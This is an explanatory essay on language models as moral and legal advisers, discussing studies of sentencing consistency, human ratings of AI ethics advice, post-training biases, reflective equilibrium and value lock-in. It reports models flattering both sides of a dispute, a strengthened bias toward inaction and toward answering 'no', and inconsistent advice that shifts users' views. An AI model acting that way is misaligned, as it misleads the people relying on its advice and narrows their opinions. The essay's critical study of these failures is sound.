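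Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a lot of control over the result. If the housing office tells the model to follow the law, applicants may never learn that a different instruction would have produced a different answer. These models can describe considerations on both sides, so they seem to fail in combining them. The three models predate GPT-5, and Katz and Zamir present their method partly as a way of testing later models.

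### Consistency and wisdom

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Other studies have found the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did.

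Less variation is an improvement if everything else stays the same. The average squared error of a set of sentences is

(average sentence − right sentence)² + variance.

Suppose the right sentence is five years, and judges give eight on average with a variance of 4. Their average squared error is 3² + 4 = 13. A model that always gives eight years has a squared error of 9. It does better than the judges because it removes the variation, but every offender still gets three years too many. A model that always gives ten years is just as consistent, but its squared error is 25.

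This calculation requires knowing the right sentence, which nobody does. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* used the judges' average as its benchmark for accuracy, so the model that always gives eight years would score as perfectly accurate.

Consistent decisions can also spread a mistake further. If a hundred judges disagree about a rule, some litigants get a bad decision, but the conflict gives a higher court a reason to review the rule. If all hundred use the same model and it misreads the rule, everyone affected gets the same bad decision, and there is no conflict to prompt a review.

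A consistent model can still be biased. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a mock-juror experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, varying details such as the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuading to convict, but showed the same psychological biases as they did.

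Different models can also consistently give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract. Suppose a supplier can earn an extra 30,000 by selling promised goods to someone else, and the original buyer would lose 10,000. Some legal scholars argue that the supplier should break the contract and pay the buyer the 10,000, since nobody ends up worse off. Others think the promise itself is a reason to deliver the goods. In one condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent. A company that uses one of these models for contract advice takes a side in that debate, perhaps without realizing it.

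Judges who use models to interpret words face a similar choice. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope this practice will make interpretation less subjective. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that the practice draws attention to how many discretionary decisions a judge must make to infer a word's ordinary meaning. The judge still has to choose a model, choose a question, and decide what to do with the answer.

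### How people rate moral advice

Researchers often evaluate moral advice by asking people which answer they think is better. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. About 900 Americans rated both sets of answers and, on average, found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a separate study, people preferred an older GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

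An earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a similar result. In 2024, they showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were wrong, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and intelligence. When told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, they could usually tell which. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the model's writing by its higher quality.

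Ratings like these are good evidence that people find a model's advice clear, considerate and acceptable, which matters because people won't follow advice that they can't understand or that insults them. The ratings are much weaker evidence that the advice is right. People who have never faced a particular dilemma judge advice about it mainly by whether it sounds reasonable and agrees with what they already believe. Post-training on human ratings pushes models towards the same qualities, as the research on flattery shows.

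American opinion on interracial marriage illustrates the problem. The polling company Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. A representative sample in 1958 would probably have given poor ratings for correctness to a columnist who defended such a marriage and good ratings to a model that advised against it.

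Even bad advice can change people's minds. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers contradicted one another. They showed 767 Americans one answer each. The participants' judgments shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most underestimated how much the answer had influenced them.

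Ratings could be more informative if researchers collected them differently. Researchers could ask raters again after they had heard the strongest objection to each answer, or compare ratings from people affected by a decision with ratings from everyone else. If the tenants and the port's managers both thought a model's ranking of flood plans was fairer than the council's, that would be stronger evidence than a high average rating from people who aren't at risk of flooding.

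### Stronger biases than people have

Researchers can look for mistakes in a model's moral judgments instead of asking whether people like them. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for such mistakes in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) by giving several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the models gave more altruistic answers to these than people did.

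Other dilemmas set a moral rule against the outcome with the greatest benefit. Here the models had a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues confirmed this in a second study with 474 participants. They also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't share, so reversing the question could reverse the models' advice. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

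Suppose the city can save forty houses by flooding three. A model answers no when one councillor asks, "Should we flood the three houses?", and no again when another asks, "Should we leave the three houses dry?" These answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong whichever moral theory is correct. Omission bias is less clearly a mistake, because many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. On their view, a strong preference for inaction is sometimes right.

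Another 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues found a similar inconsistency. They presented models with real moral conflicts, described from one side and then the other. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person who was wronged that they were in the right.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training was the likely source of both biases. If so, developers added the biases, perhaps while training the models to refuse harmful requests, and the models didn't inherit them from human writing.

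These results are compatible with the high ratings for GPT-4o's advice. Participants in Dillion and colleagues' study read answers to single dilemmas, and a person can't see from one answer that the model would have said the opposite if asked differently.

### Whom to protect first

A closer look at the port and the old quarter shows how much of a moral disagreement facts can settle. Suppose a flood would cost the port's owners 20 million and the old quarter's tenants 6 million, and that the owners' incomes are three times the tenants'. Counted one for one, the port's loss is larger. But losing a given sum usually hurts a poorer person more. Economists sometimes allow for this by multiplying the poorer group's losses by

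(richer income / poorer income)^η,

where η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, the tenants' losses count three times, for a total of 18 million, and the port still comes first. If η is 1.3, the figure that the British Treasury's guidance has used, they count about 4.2 times, for a total of 25 million, and the old quarter comes first. Researchers can study how people value money at different incomes, but whether the city should use such weights is a moral question.

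The philosopher John Rawls described a way to work on questions like this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with your most confident judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and continue until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. On this view, people can improve their moral beliefs by finding and removing conflicts among the beliefs they already have, without measuring anything.

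Suppose the city council once chose a bus route worth 5 million to poorer residents over a road worth 20 million to people with three times their income. That choice makes sense only if the poorer group's gains count at least four times as much, and at that weight the tenants' 6 million counts as 24 million. A councillor who still approves of the bus route but wants to protect the port first must change one of these judgments or name a relevant difference, such as the jobs that the port provides. A model that had read thirty years of minutes could find this conflict even if no councillor remembered the bus route. If Rawls is right, the model's advice could be better than any one councillor's view, even though it used only material already in the files.

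Critics object that a set of beliefs can be consistent and wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs fit together does nothing to justify them unless they had some credibility to begin with. Suppose the city has always counted only insured losses, and hardly any of the tenants have insurance. A model searching for inconsistencies among the budgets, the bus route and the flood plans may then find none, even though the tenants' furniture is valued at nothing throughout.

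The usual reply is that people should test their judgments against competing moral theories and facts about society, as well as against their other judgments. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's idea, called this wide reflective equilibrium. A councillor who asked why an uninsured bed matters less than an insured one would probably struggle to find a reason she would accept if the bed were hers. A model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy might raise that question even if nobody in the city had. The reply doesn't help if the wider culture shares the mistake.

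Law has the same problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests training a model on past cases to check whether new rulings are consistent with them. Such a tool could catch a judge who treats similar people differently. But in 1896 the US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation under the doctrine of "separate but equal", and it didn't reject that doctrine for public schools until 1954. A tool that extrapolated from most of the earlier cases might have flagged the 1954 decision as an error. A better tool might have detected that the older decisions fit badly with the court's recent rulings against segregation in several graduate schools. Whether the old doctrine or the new one is more consistent with past cases depends on which cases the tool treats as fixed.

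Some philosophers deny that there is any moral standard beyond human judgment. Sharon Street, for example, argues that what is valuable depends on what creatures care about. On such a view, a model can't discover that all possible human judgment is mistaken. It could still improve on people's actual judgments, because people often lack facts or contradict themselves. But if the councillors knew all the relevant facts, were perfectly consistent and still disagreed about the port, there might be no further answer for a model to find.

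Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, would say that an answer may still exist. But training a model to find it requires a way to check its answers, and developers have nothing like the proof assistants used in mathematics. The main evidence they have about moral truth is human moral judgment, so in practice realists and their opponents would have to train models on much the same material.

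If no further argument will settle the dispute, the council can still make its procedure fairer. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement that all the members might accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. In experiments involving more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. But a statement that everyone accepts may still be unjust, and the council would have to include the tenants in the group.

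### Fixing present opinion in place

When many people consult the same model, its advice can change the opinions that later models learn from. Suppose 60 of the city's 100 most active residents want to protect the port first and 40 want to protect the old quarter. A low-temperature model trained on their letters recommends the port. If consulting it changes the minds of a tenth of those who disagree each year, only about 14 still favor the old quarter after ten years. The next model is then trained on opinions split about 86 to 14 instead of 60 to 40, even though nobody has learned anything new about floods or fairness.

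Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They worry that a model learns people's beliefs and repeats them, and that people then treat the repetition as independent support. If people trust the model enough, and the model relies heavily enough on what they write, the whole group can become confident in a false belief. This feedback loop is a mechanism for what Bender and colleagues had called value-lock.

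Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the people, and saw views become less diverse. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, they found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' ideas after new versions came out. The timing fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A new version can attract different users or encourage different uses, and people can ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions.

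Conversation with a model can also weaken a fixed belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the model which way to argue, though, and it could draw on good evidence that the theories were false. In a dispute over whom to protect first, it wouldn't have an answer like that to defend.

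Qiu and colleagues explored one possible safeguard in *ProgressGym* (2024), which contains texts from nine centuries and models trained on different periods. Researchers can use it to test whether a system can learn how moral opinion changes over time, not only what people believe now. A system that extended past trends in moral opinion might have anticipated the change in opinion on interracial marriage. It would also extend a trend toward worse opinions, so someone still has to judge which past changes were improvements.

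As a simpler precaution, the city could record what the tenants and the port's managers think before either group consults a model, and keep those answers separate from anything written afterwards. A later council could then check whether opinions had changed because of new evidence or because everyone had consulted the same model.
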